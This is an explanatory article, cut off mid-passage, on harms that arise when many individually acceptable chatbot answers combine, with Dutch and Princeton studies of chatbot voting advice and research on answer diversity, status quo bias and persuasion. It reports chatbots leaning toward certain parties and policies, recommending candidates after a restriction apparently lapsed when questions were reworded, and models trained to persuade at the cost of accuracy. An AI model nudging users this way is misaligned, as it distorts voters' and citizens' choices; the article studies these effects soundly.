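# Population-scale harms from individually acceptable AI outputs

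## How acceptable outputs can add up to harm

Some harms from AI systems arise from many answers combined, even though each answer looks fine on its own. The concern applies above all to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a single model answers millions of people. If a chatbot recommends the same good restaurant to every visitor to a city, each visitor gets sound advice, but the restaurant becomes overcrowded. Researchers worry about more serious suspected cases, ranging from voting advice to share trading. In all of them, the usual safety checks examine too small a unit, such as a single answer, to reveal the harm.

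### How reviewers judge one output at a time

Most checks on AI systems test whether a single answer or conversation follows a policy, which is a set of rules about what the system may produce. People, red teams and automatic classifiers all do this per-output review.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. A tester writes a prompt that might draw out a harmful response, and a person or a second model decides whether the response breaks the policy. Testers often reuse collections of such prompts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate these collections, and compared four widely used ones. AdvBench holds 500 adversarial strings, HarmBench about 2,400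 test cases, BeaverTails 30,207 pairs of questions and answers, and HH-RLHF about 38,000 comparisons. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of prompts that produced a violation. Because each response is judged separately, this rate doesn't depend on how the responses relate to one another.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one, and developers use many such preferences to train the model. Both responses are candidates for the same user, so the rater never compares what different users were told.

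Automated filters do the same job during use. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes guardrails that inspect prompts, outputs and actions. Some check an action before the system carries it out, others review the record afterwards, and a filter may refer suspicious cases to a human. Großmann also collects results on how such filters fail, including proofs that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Aggregate harm is a separate problem, because even a filter that made no mistakes would allow outputs that are each acceptable on their own.

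Practitioners have partly noticed the gap. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace red teaming back to military war-gaming and computer security, where the threat is an enemy who tries to break the system, and they argue that this inheritance sidelines systemic harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team that finds no risk has not shown that the risk is low, because bugs often evade detection. Aggregate harm may occur even when no individual answer contains a bug to detect.

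### What counts as aggregate harm

Aggregate harm arises from many outputs together, each of which would pass review on its own. This last condition distinguishes it from other problems that also grow with the number of users.

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 answers, or about ten times in a million. Großmann rightly points out that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures at such volumes. But a reviewer who saw any of those ten answers would reject it, so reviewing more answers or improving the filter helps, and the harm falls in proportion to the number of failures. These measures don't work on an aggregate harm because there is no bad answer to remove.

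Coordinated misuse is harder to separate from aggregate harm. Großmann imagines a small hacking group that runs into unfamiliar software and asks a model to explain the architecture, interpret some logs and adapt existing code. As with aggregate harm, each answer is permissible on its own, and together the answers may make a break-in possible. But a single group is collecting them to carry out a plan, so an investigator can link its accounts, compare the requests and block the group. The users behind an aggregate harm are strangers with ordinary purposes, and blocking any one of them would not prevent the harm.

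*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the fullest statement of the idea so far, draws the same distinction. It contrasts one toxic output, which it regards as a fault in the model, with a million coherent and policy-compliant submissions that swamp a public agency. In its worked example, a citizen generates thousands of comments on a proposed regulation, which looks a good deal like misuse by one person. A month later the group published a longer draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, with a better example. In this one, the agency verifies everybody's identity, nobody cheats and every submission is admissible, but AI ghostwriting has become universal. As a result, officials can no longer use fluency, structure and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care.

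Both drafts are arguments about mechanisms, with little measurement to support this one. Their closest real example came after the 2020 US election, when activists, without using AI, flooded local offices with public records requests and Maricopa County had to move staff away from running elections. This shows that requests can overwhelm such a channel, but not whether AI has caused this to happen.

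*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) makes a related point about single products. A chatbot usually consists of a model plus instructions, filters, databases and outside services, often controlled by different companies. Auditors tend to test each part alone, or the finished application as a black box, so they miss how the parts interact. In the paper's example, an employee writes to a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines, a classifier reports a crisis, a crisis plan follows, and a moment of stress ends up as a formal report. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise asks for tests of whole systems alongside tests of single models. The same reasoning applies to aggregate harm, because sound parts do not guarantee a sound whole. But a cascade runs through the components that serve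 one user, so a patient auditor with full access could find it in one conversation, whereas aggregate harm arises across many users.

### Four routes from answers to harm

Many people who consult the same model may get the same answer, so they are not consulting separate advisers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the outputs of parallel copies of a model need not be independent and that organisations that share a model may share its weaknesses. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues connect this to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently. Adding voters does not make the majority more reliable if they all take their errors from the same model.

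A small bias can add up when a model repeats it across many answers. If a neutral adviser would say yes to a question half the time and a model says yes 51 times in 100, the model will give about 10,000 extra yeses over a million answers, whereas chance alone would typically move the total by about 500. None of those yeses is odd in itself. Anthropic, which develops Claude, acknowledges in its document on how its models should behave that Claude nudging people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, because Claude talks with so many people at once.

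Users may also overuse something they share, either a limited resource, such as a road or officials' reading time, or a signal that loses its value once everyone sends it, such as the fluent comments above. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the officials' attention as a congestion game, in which each person gains by submitting more but the channel slows for everyone. This can happen even when the answers don't resemble each other, because a hundred thousand different comments fill the queue just as identical ones would.

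Finally, advice can change the world it describes. Großmann cites a predictive policing example from Ensign and colleagues (2018). A program sends more officers to a district, the officers record more crime there, and the program learns from those records and sends still more. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Each day's decision is reasonable given the data, but the data depend on where the program sent officers before. Großmann suspects that something similar could happen to values if widespread use of AI shifts the preferences people use to judge it. So far, this is an argument without measurements to support it.

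### Why one answer cannot settle the matter

In per-output review, a reviewer can pass every answer correctly and still not know whether the answers are harmful in aggregate. The reviewer sees one answer at a time, but aggregate harm depends on how the answers to different users relate to each other, and the content of a single answer doesn't determine that. The first two of these premises are close to definitions, and an example with two imaginary advisers is enough to establish the third.

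Suppose two advisers answer a yes/no question on which either reply is defensible. The first tosses a coin for each user, while the second tosses one coin every morning and gives everyone that day's result. With either adviser, each user has a 50% chance of hearing yes, and a reviewer who reads one conversation cannot tell which adviser produced it. But with a million users a day, the first adviser almost always says yes to between 49.9% and 50.1% of them, while the second says yes to all of them or none.

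Real systems presumably fall somewhere between the two, and a standard formula covers the whole range. Write Xᵢ = 1 if user i hears yes and Xᵢ = 0 otherwise. Let each Xᵢ have variance σ², and let any two of them have correlation ρ, which is 0 for the fresh coins and 1 for the morning coin. The variance of the average over N users adds up the variances of the single answers and the covariances of all pairs, and divides by N²:

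Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N²

There are N single answers, and N(N−1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρσ² each. Rearranging gives

Var(average) = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding users shrinks the first term but not the second, which does not contain N. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models trading in a simulated market, likewise predicts that correlated risk persists as the number of models grows.

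At even odds σ² is 0.25. For a million recommendations the formula gives these values:

| Correlation ρ between two users' answers | Standard deviation of the share saying yes | Number of independent answers that would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 percentage points | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 points | about 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 5 points | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 15.8 points | about 10 |
| 1 | 50 points | 1 |

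With a correlation of just 0.1, two users picked at random get the same answer 55% of the time instead of 50%. An adviser can produce this correlation by using that morning's coin toss to answer slightly under a third of users, chosen at random, and tossing a fresh coin for each of the others. About 66% of users then hear yes on some days, and about 34% on the others.

The correlation that makes the share swing like this raises the expected harm when the damage grows faster than the number of yeses, for instance because something breaks at a threshold. If each yes does its user a fixed amount of harm and the harms simply add up, both advisers do the same damage on average. To see the effect of a threshold, suppose yes means the northern road out of a city and no means the southern one, all users follow the advice, and either road jams once more than 60% of users take it. With fresh coins,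 neither road ever jams. With the one-third mixture, one of the roads gets 66% of users each day and jams.

Who is harmed can matter as well as how much harm is done. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most readers would judge a policy more severely if the 1,000 all came from one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans, than if they were chosen at random. The total harm and the greatest harm to any one person are the same in both cases.

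The formula describes variation around an average, so it does not capture a permanent lean, which moves the average itself, or a feedback loop that changes the odds over time. Also, ρ should be compared with the correlation expected without the AI system, not with zero. Human advisers read the same newspapers and went to the same schools, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that political scientists have long considered strict independence among voters unrealistic. If human advisers already had a correlation of 0.08, the share would swing by 14.1 points without any AI, and a model with a correlation of 0.1 would add less than two points.

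### Asking what would happen if everyone received the answer

A reviewer might object that they can read a single answer and still ask what would happen if everyone received it. People reason this way about ordinary conduct too. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) calls this universalization. A person considering an act imagines a world in which everybody feels free to do it, and allows the act if that world goes well.

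In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and treating replies as "more like policies than individual choices". If the users ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are curious or careful and a few may mean harm, so the best reply is the one that does best across the whole group. This improves on judging each user alone. But the exercise adds up what each user might do separately, so it accounts for the rare dangerous user but not for harmless users whose actions cause harm in combination, although Anthropic does worry elsewhere in the guidance about the homogenization of views.

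Asking what would happen if everyone got the same answer works best when many users do get it. A reviewer can easily foresee the queue when an assistant sends many users to the same restaurant. But the question does not distinguish between the two coin-tossing advisers. "Take the northern road" would cause a jam if everyone heard it, so a reviewer would reject that answer even from the adviser who tosses a fresh coin for each user, whose users never cause a jam. Applied strictly, the question would rule out recommending either road. The reviewer needs to know how many people actually receive the answer, which cannot be learned from the answer alone.

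Asking what would happen if everyone got the same answer can reveal crowding, but only if the reviewer knows the capacity of the thing being crowded and asks about that kind of help rather than the exact text, since the texts may all differ. The question misses a lean. Giving everyone a reasonable yes looks fine, and so does giving everyone a reasonable no, but the harm comes from giving one of them 51% of the time, which can't be seen in either answer. To detect feedback, the reviewer would have to predict how people will react and what the system will learn from their reaction. A shrewd reviewer might guess that a policing program could learn from records it helped create, but could hardly guess how fast the effect would grow. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* makes the general point that universalizing takes effort and a lot of information. The question is a quick way to raise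 a suspicion, but someone has to look at the population to test it.

### Three levels of evidence

What an investigator can establish depends on what they have collected.

With one answer, they can say whether it is accurate, polite and within policy. They can say nothing about a lean or a correlation.

A sample of answers, from many users or many repetitions of a question, can reveal both if there is a baseline to compare it with. The sample size needed depends on the size of the effect, and the sample must also cover the right span of time. Someone who gathers 10,000 answers from the morning-coin adviser on one day will conclude that it always says yes, or always says no. Only answers from many days will show that they depend on a shared coin flip.

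The most demanding level links the answers to what users then did: how they voted, where they applied, what they bought. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) also supports measuring at this level. Personalized systems adapt to their users, so isolated outputs and one-off tests cannot fully describe the harm, and simulated audits may miss what real users experience. Evaluators have mostly worked at lower levels. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a survey of measures for the ethical evaluation of AI, found that 57.3% of them assess the model, 42.6% the output, and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (some measures cover more than one). Evaluators do consider large-scale effects, since 25.9% of the measures address harms to the social system, but they less often measure at the levels where such effects would become visible.

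The two-road example shows how much the last level can change the conclusion. A sample of answers shows that 66% of users on a given day were told to take the northern road, which is more than it can carry. But if only one driver in five follows the advice and the rest split evenly, about 53% drive north and neither road jams.

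## Voting advice from chatbots, 2025–2026

An election combines millions of separate choices, so even a slight bias in the advice chatbots give voters could affect the result. In October 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that four chatbots, when asked for voting advice, ranked one of the same two parties first more than half the time. A year later, researchers at Princeton University sent election questions to ChatGPT through real people's accounts and found that it almost never chose a candidate before the vote. Neither study tracked how people voted.

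### The Dutch test

Many Dutch voters consult an online voting aid before an election. The two best known, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask about 30 policy questions and show which party's views are closest to the voter's. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), a regular report on AI by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a test of chatbots based on these aids. The authority used statements from both aids to create voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It gave the profiles to the chatbots and asked each for a top three. It then checked which parties the chatbots named and whether the advice fitted the party each profile was based on.

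The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 invented profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *Fact check* (2025) reports 200 for each party in parliament. These figures conflict, since at 200 per party, 1,500 profiles would cover only seven or eight parties.

The chatbots ranked either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. The PVV came first in about 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). *Don't ask AI for election advice* (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two parties' combined share was over 80% for one chatbot. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect. The chatbots mostly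 matched progressive profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and conservative ones with the PVV, and almost never suggested parties in the middle. They hardly ever put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB first, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

If every party had the same number of profiles, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report, a perfect adviser would name each party first equally often. Press reports on the test mention eleven parties, so the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA should together come first in at most 2 of every 11 answers, or about 18%, compared with the 56% observed. At least 38% of all answers therefore put one of these two parties first for a profile based on another party.

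Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Euronews that language models work by statistical prediction, so a leading party on the voter's side of the spectrum may come out as a "safe choice". He added that the models can fail to separate parties that agree on most issues. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were forecast to win the most seats, which fits his explanation. But size and publicity can't explain everything, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less press coverage, surprisingly often, and they seldom put the VVD first, although it had led Dutch governments from 2010 to 2024.

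### Faulty answers and reasonable ones

The Dutch result is only partly a case of aggregate harm, which requires each answer to pass review on its own. If a profile matches the CDA on every statement and a chatbot recommends the PVV, the answer is wrong, and a reviewer could catch the error by filling in StemWijzer. Some providers had also said they were taking steps to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but the authority found that these steps often failed. A reviewer applying a rule against voting advice would reject every answer that recommends a party.

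Other answers are harder to fault. Suppose 1,000 left-wing voters agree equally with GroenLinks-PvdA and the smaller Socialist Party (SP), so either party is a good recommendation. A chatbot that always names the larger party gives every voter sound advice, but the SP gets no recommendations, when choosing between the two at random would give it about 500. Van der Burgt's remark about similar parties suggests that some of the Dutch answers were of this kind. The 56% figure includes both such near-ties and plain errors. An auditor could separate them by comparing how well the recommended party and the best-matching party fit each profile.

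IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a second Dutch test, in which testers asked chatbots what would be good for the Netherlands. ChatGPT named the social-liberal party D66 in three-quarters of cases, on the grounds that it had recently shared responsibility for governing. Grok usually chose the VVD, Gemini's choice varied, partly with the chat history, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer. This test comes closer to a pure case because the question includes nothing about the voter's own views, so no answer can misread them, and ChatGPT's concentration on one party is visible only when its answers are counted together.

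D66 was also one of the parties that chatbots rarely put first in the authority's test. The direction of a lean evidently depends on how the voter asks, so an auditor who tries only one wording may misjudge it. The overall effect also depends on which chatbot people use. If voters split evenly between ChatGPT and Grok, the tilts towards D66 and the VVD would give neither party the advantage it would have if everyone used the same chatbot.

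The authority repeated its warning before the municipal elections of March 2026. In its follow-up study, the same four chatbots systematically overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*. Here, too, a single answer can look fine if it names a national party that stands in the voter's town and suits her. A reviewer would need that town's ballot to notice the missing local party, and answers from many towns to see that the omission is systematic.

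### ChatGPT in real accounts before and after the US midterms

In the American study, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited ChatGPT around the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers recruited people in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with close Senate races. The study had 160 participants before the vote and 167 about a week after it, between 11 and 14 November. Participants described their politics and installed a browser extension, which sent a fixed set of election questions through each person's own ChatGPT account and recorded the replies.

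ChatGPT answered each question four times, twice with its memory on, so that it could draw on the user's earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. Its answers to the same question vary by chance, so the researchers used the repeats to measure that variation and test whether memory made a further difference. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

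In one question before the election, the user named the cost of living as their main concern and asked which Texas Senate candidate to support. ChatGPT normally set out the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user. It recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. A week after the vote, when volunteers asked whom they should have voted for, it picked someone in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), mostly Democrats. Memory made no difference to how often it picked someone, with 17 picks under each setting.

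Recommendations made after the polls close can't change votes, but they suggest that the earlier restraint depended on something fairly narrow. The election was over and the questions were now in the past tense, and the researchers say they cannot tell which change mattered. They could have found out by also asking in the past tense before the vote. If the tense alone made the difference, a voter could have avoided the restraint by rewording the question.

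The sources also changed. Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. Princeton CITP notes that the loss of this source coincided with the new recommendations but does not claim that it caused them, and describes all its results as preliminary.

Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse all requests for voting advice, as they refuse to help with improvised weapons. ChatGPT came close to this before the midterms. Almost none of the pre-election answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate, but the two judges still placed them 0.60 points from neutral on average. After the election, the average distance was 0.76 points. These figures count tilts towards either party, so they do not show that the answers favoured one party overall.

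The answers to a repeated set of news questions do suggest a tilt. Their average rating was −0.93 before the vote and −0.92 after it, which is towards the Democratic side. A tilt this steady is more directly relevant to aggregate harm than the 34 recommendations are, since it could affect anyone who asks about the news. But the ratings also lack a baseline. The judges are language models and may have leans of their own, and accurate reporting on a Republican administration's troubles can read as favourable to Democrats. Having the same judges rate newspaper articles about the same events would provide a baseline.

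With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it, though the second figure could plausibly be chance (p = 0.07). In an evenly divided electorate, equal shifts towards the two parties would cancel out in the vote total, unlike a shift towards the same party for all users. Each side would still hear slightly more of what it already believed.

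### Why invented profiles and real accounts can disagree

Much of the contrast probably comes from the different questions put to the chatbots. The Dutch authority asked for a top three, which shows which parties a chatbot names when it has to choose. Princeton's volunteers asked an ordinary question that ChatGPT could answer without choosing. The studies also differ in country, date, voting system and choice of chatbots, and OpenAI had added election sources for the midterms, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the use of invented profiles.

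Even with identical chatbots and questions, the two methods can produce different totals because they weight users differently. Let wₖ be the share of users with political profile k, and pₖ the chance that the chatbot recommends party A to such a user. The share of all users who hear "party A" is then

Share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Suppose a chatbot recommends party A to 90% of its own supporters, to 60% of people who favour a similar party, and to no one in a third group made up of everyone else. In a test with equal numbers from all three groups, A gets 50% of the recommendations. If real users divide 20%, 10% and 70% between the groups, A gets 24%, even though the chatbot behaves the same way. The Dutch percentages therefore show how chatbots respond to particular profiles, but they don't predict how often chatbots would recommend each party to actual voters.

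Real accounts also have a history of past conversations, which an invented profile typed into a new account lacks. At the end of each session, Princeton's volunteers asked ChatGPT what it knew about them from earlier chats. Its answers mentioned conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of participants before the vote and 50% after it.

Auditing through volunteers has its own weaknesses. People who agree to install an extension may not be typical users. The 576 answers came from at most 160 volunteers, so they are not 576 independent observations. The questions were scripted, so it is unknown how users would have phrased them or whether they would have asked them at all. A panel of this size would also include few supporters of very small parties, whereas an auditor who invents user profiles can create as many as needed.

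### How many votes could move

The potential effect depends first on how many people ask chatbots for voting advice. De León and colleagues report a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the 2025 election, in which 10% said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, parties or election issues, 13% said they might, and 77% thought it unlikely. The share who said they were likely to ask was 17.2% among those aged 18 to 34, 8.4% among those aged 35 to 54, and 5.9% among older people.

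From this, de León and colleagues estimate that 1.8 million people nationwide could be asking chatbots for voting advice. That is 10% of the Dutch population of about 18 million, which includes children, so the number of voters must be lower. On the other hand, they suspect that some respondents were reluctant to admit asking. The survey measured intentions, and fewer people may actually ask. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that 5% of Dutch people, and 11% of those aged 18 to 34, use chatbots for news.

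A simple formula turns such figures into votes. Let a be the share of voters who ask a chatbot, and f the share of these who vote as it recommends, whatever they had planned. Let r be the share of askers who receive a recommendation for a given party, and s the share who would have voted for it anyway. If the followers are typical of all askers, the party's gain as a share of the total vote is

Gain = a × f × (r − s)

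The figures for the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together are based on r = 56%, from the Dutch test, and on the assumption that 40% of askers would have chosen one of the two without advice. The Dutch lower house has 150 seats, so one seat is about 0.67% of the vote. The last column shows the loss for a party that chatbots never recommend. Such a party loses a share a × f of its voters if they ask chatbots and follow the advice as often as everyone else.

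| Voters who ask (a) | Askers who follow (f) | Joint gain for the two parties | Approximate seats | Votes lost by a party never recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.08 points | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.16 points | 0.2 | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.8 points | 1.2 | 5% |
| 23% | 50% | 1.84 points | 2.8 | 11.5% |

The last row assumes that everyone who answered "maybe" does ask and that half of all askers follow the advice, which is probably far too high. The first two rows would matter only in a very close race. All four rows use the Dutch mix of recommendations, which came from evenly spread profiles and an explicit request for a ranking. If ChatGPT treated Dutch voters as it treated Princeton's volunteers before the midterms, few of them would receive a recommendation. If 56% of the askers already favoured the two parties, their combined gain would be zero, though individual voters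 might still switch.

The least certain quantity is f. People often turn to voting aids in the last days of a campaign, according to de León and colleagues, and undecided voters may be more willing than others to take advice. Experiments on how far chatbots shift opinions give some indication of f, but people may not vote in line with the opinions they express in a survey. None of the studies described here measured an effect on an election result. To estimate one, researchers could encourage a random half of a large panel to consult a chatbot before an election, record what it recommended, and compare how the two halves voted.

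## Narrower information and shifted opinions

People also ask chatbots to explain history, science or public policy, and critics worry that this narrows the range of public opinion. The worry combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: chatbots' answers vary less than other sources, people who read them change their views, and the population's views become more alike. Researchers have measured the variety of answers directly, and experiments show that chatbots can shift opinions when instructed to persuade. There is hardly any direct evidence that a population's opinions converge, and chatbots might even make them diverge.

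### Counting the claims in 1.7 million answers

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared the variety of information in 27 language models with that of a Google search. The models came from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), and the 155 topics ranged from nuclear weapons to the Falklands War and K-pop. The researchers used the same 200 prompts for each topic, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered each prompt twice, once from its training alone and once with extracts from relevant web pages added to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), for a total of about 1.7 million answers.

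The researchers then used another language model to break the answers into about 70 million separate claims. Many of these made the same point in different words, so they had to be grouped by meaning. Similar wording is a poor guide to meaning: "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added score 0.94 for similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The researchers therefore used a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and matched two claims only if each implied the other.

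To score variety, they borrowed a measure from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity, which biologists use to compare the range of species in different places. If pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i, the score is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A source that makes ten different claims equally often scores 10. If one claim makes up 91% of its output and the other nine make up 1% each, it scores only about 1.6, because a reader will nearly always meet the same claim. The score is an effective number of claims, so a source with twice the score is twice as varied. It also takes longer to see the full range of a varied source, so the researchers trimmed the larger samples to make the comparison fair.

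The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110 on average, while GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. Search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives GPT-5's shortfall as 18.7%. Wright and colleagues consider their estimate a minimum because they sampled the search results less completely than the models.

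Newer models scored higher than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. Retrieval also helped, adding about 657 to an average score of 940. It helped more with topics from the United States than with those from many other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from there. For five of the eight countries they checked against Wikipedia, the models' claims matched the English pages significantly better than the local-language pages.

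These scores describe the pool of information that many readers draw on, not what one person sees. Someone who asks GPT-5 about the Berlin Wall gets one answer, and someone who searches may open one page. The comparison also counts all 40 search results. If most people open only the first two or three, searchers as a group may see less variety than the study suggests, and perhaps less than GPT-5's users do.

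### Could less variety mean fewer errors?

A source can also be varied because it is wrong in many different ways. Twenty web pages that give 20 different dates for a battle score higher for variety than 20 answers that all give the correct date. Wright and colleagues did not score accuracy and acknowledge that variety needs to be weighed alongside factuality and relevance.

Some narrowing is welcome. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Horizon* that the later stages of training should make a model more accurate and less toxic, which may reduce the range of likely answers. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) give examples of welcome and unwelcome narrowing. Language models produce efficient code more often than it appears in their training data, but they may also write only positive reviews of books that had a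 mixed reception.

The Copenhagen results are mixed on whether errors explain some of the variety. Small models, which generally make more mistakes, were more varied than large ones, so some of their variety may be errors. But GPT-5 was far more varied than GPT-4o, which is older and generally less accurate. By a rough estimate, errors would explain the whole gap between GPT-5 and search if about one in six of the distinct claims from search were false and all of GPT-5's were true. Fact-checking a random sample of claims from each source, especially the rare ones, would show how much of the gap is real.

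*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that even correct answers can narrow access to knowledge if a model keeps offering one explanation where several are valid. Suppose a model always explains the French Revolution through bread prices and never through political ideas. A reviewer would have no reason to reject any of these answers, but a generation of students could miss the political explanation.

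### A lean towards existing policy

Answers can also lean in one direction. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo report a clear example in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). They wrote policy dilemmas in which cutting emissions conflicted with another goal, such as protecting wildlife or consumer freedom.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a chatbot whose advice favors the existing policy. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should stop while birds migrate, which would give up 1% of the emissions they save, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

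The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. An adviser who looked only at the trade-off would favour going ahead equally often in both cases.

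ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports this as "7.5 times more likely", but the go-ahead rates were 70% and 34%, so a go-ahead was only about twice as likely. Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66). The 7.5 figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios and chatbots.

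Both answers about the turbines are defensible, so reviewing each output separately would miss the lean. Using a mixture of chatbots would not remove it, because the choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation here. In one of the Dutch voting tests, by contrast, the leans of different chatbots could partly offset each other.

The cause is less clear. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which language models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. The models also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing. That habit alone could produce a lean towards existing policy, because answering "no" to both "Should we introduce this?" and "Should we repeal this?" leaves things as they are. Asking "Should we keep this?" would help separate a preference for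 inaction from a tendency to say "no".

Some caution about change is also reasonable, since replacing a policy has drawbacks, and the Waterloo researchers do not recommend removing the bias entirely. They worry that a preference for leaving things alone slows the move away from the present high-emission system. The same preference would protect a climate policy once it was in force. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes and home heating. They studied only the chatbots' answers, so the effect on people's decisions is unknown.

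### How far chatbots move opinions

Experiments on persuasion measure how text affects readers' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants used a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, moved towards that side. The experiment is a good model for a slant hidden in a useful tool because the participants wanted help with writing, not advice on what to think.

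Two larger studies from December 2025 used whole conversations. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points. These figures measure changes in how people rated the candidates, not how they voted.

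In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the shift remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so fact-checking individual answers could catch part of the problem.

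The effects can be smaller, even when the chatbot argues for a well-supported position. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports Australian research in which conversations with ChatGPT changed some sceptics' views, but the changes were small and inconsistent and tended to fade.

The large conversation experiments show what chatbots can do when their operators instruct them to persuade people. Most people use chatbots that have no such instructions, and they may pay less attention than volunteers in an experiment. None of these experiments tested what people believe after receiving the narrower information that Wright and colleagues measured, or answers that favor existing policies, as the Waterloo chatbots' answers did. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to learn about a topic from a chatbot or a search engine, then asking them a month later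 what they know and think about it.

### Whether a population's views converge

Even a lasting shift in opinions need not make them more alike. Suppose a person's opinion is x on a scale from 0 to 100, and talking to a chatbot moves it a fraction λ of the way towards some value m:

New opinion = x + λ(m − x)

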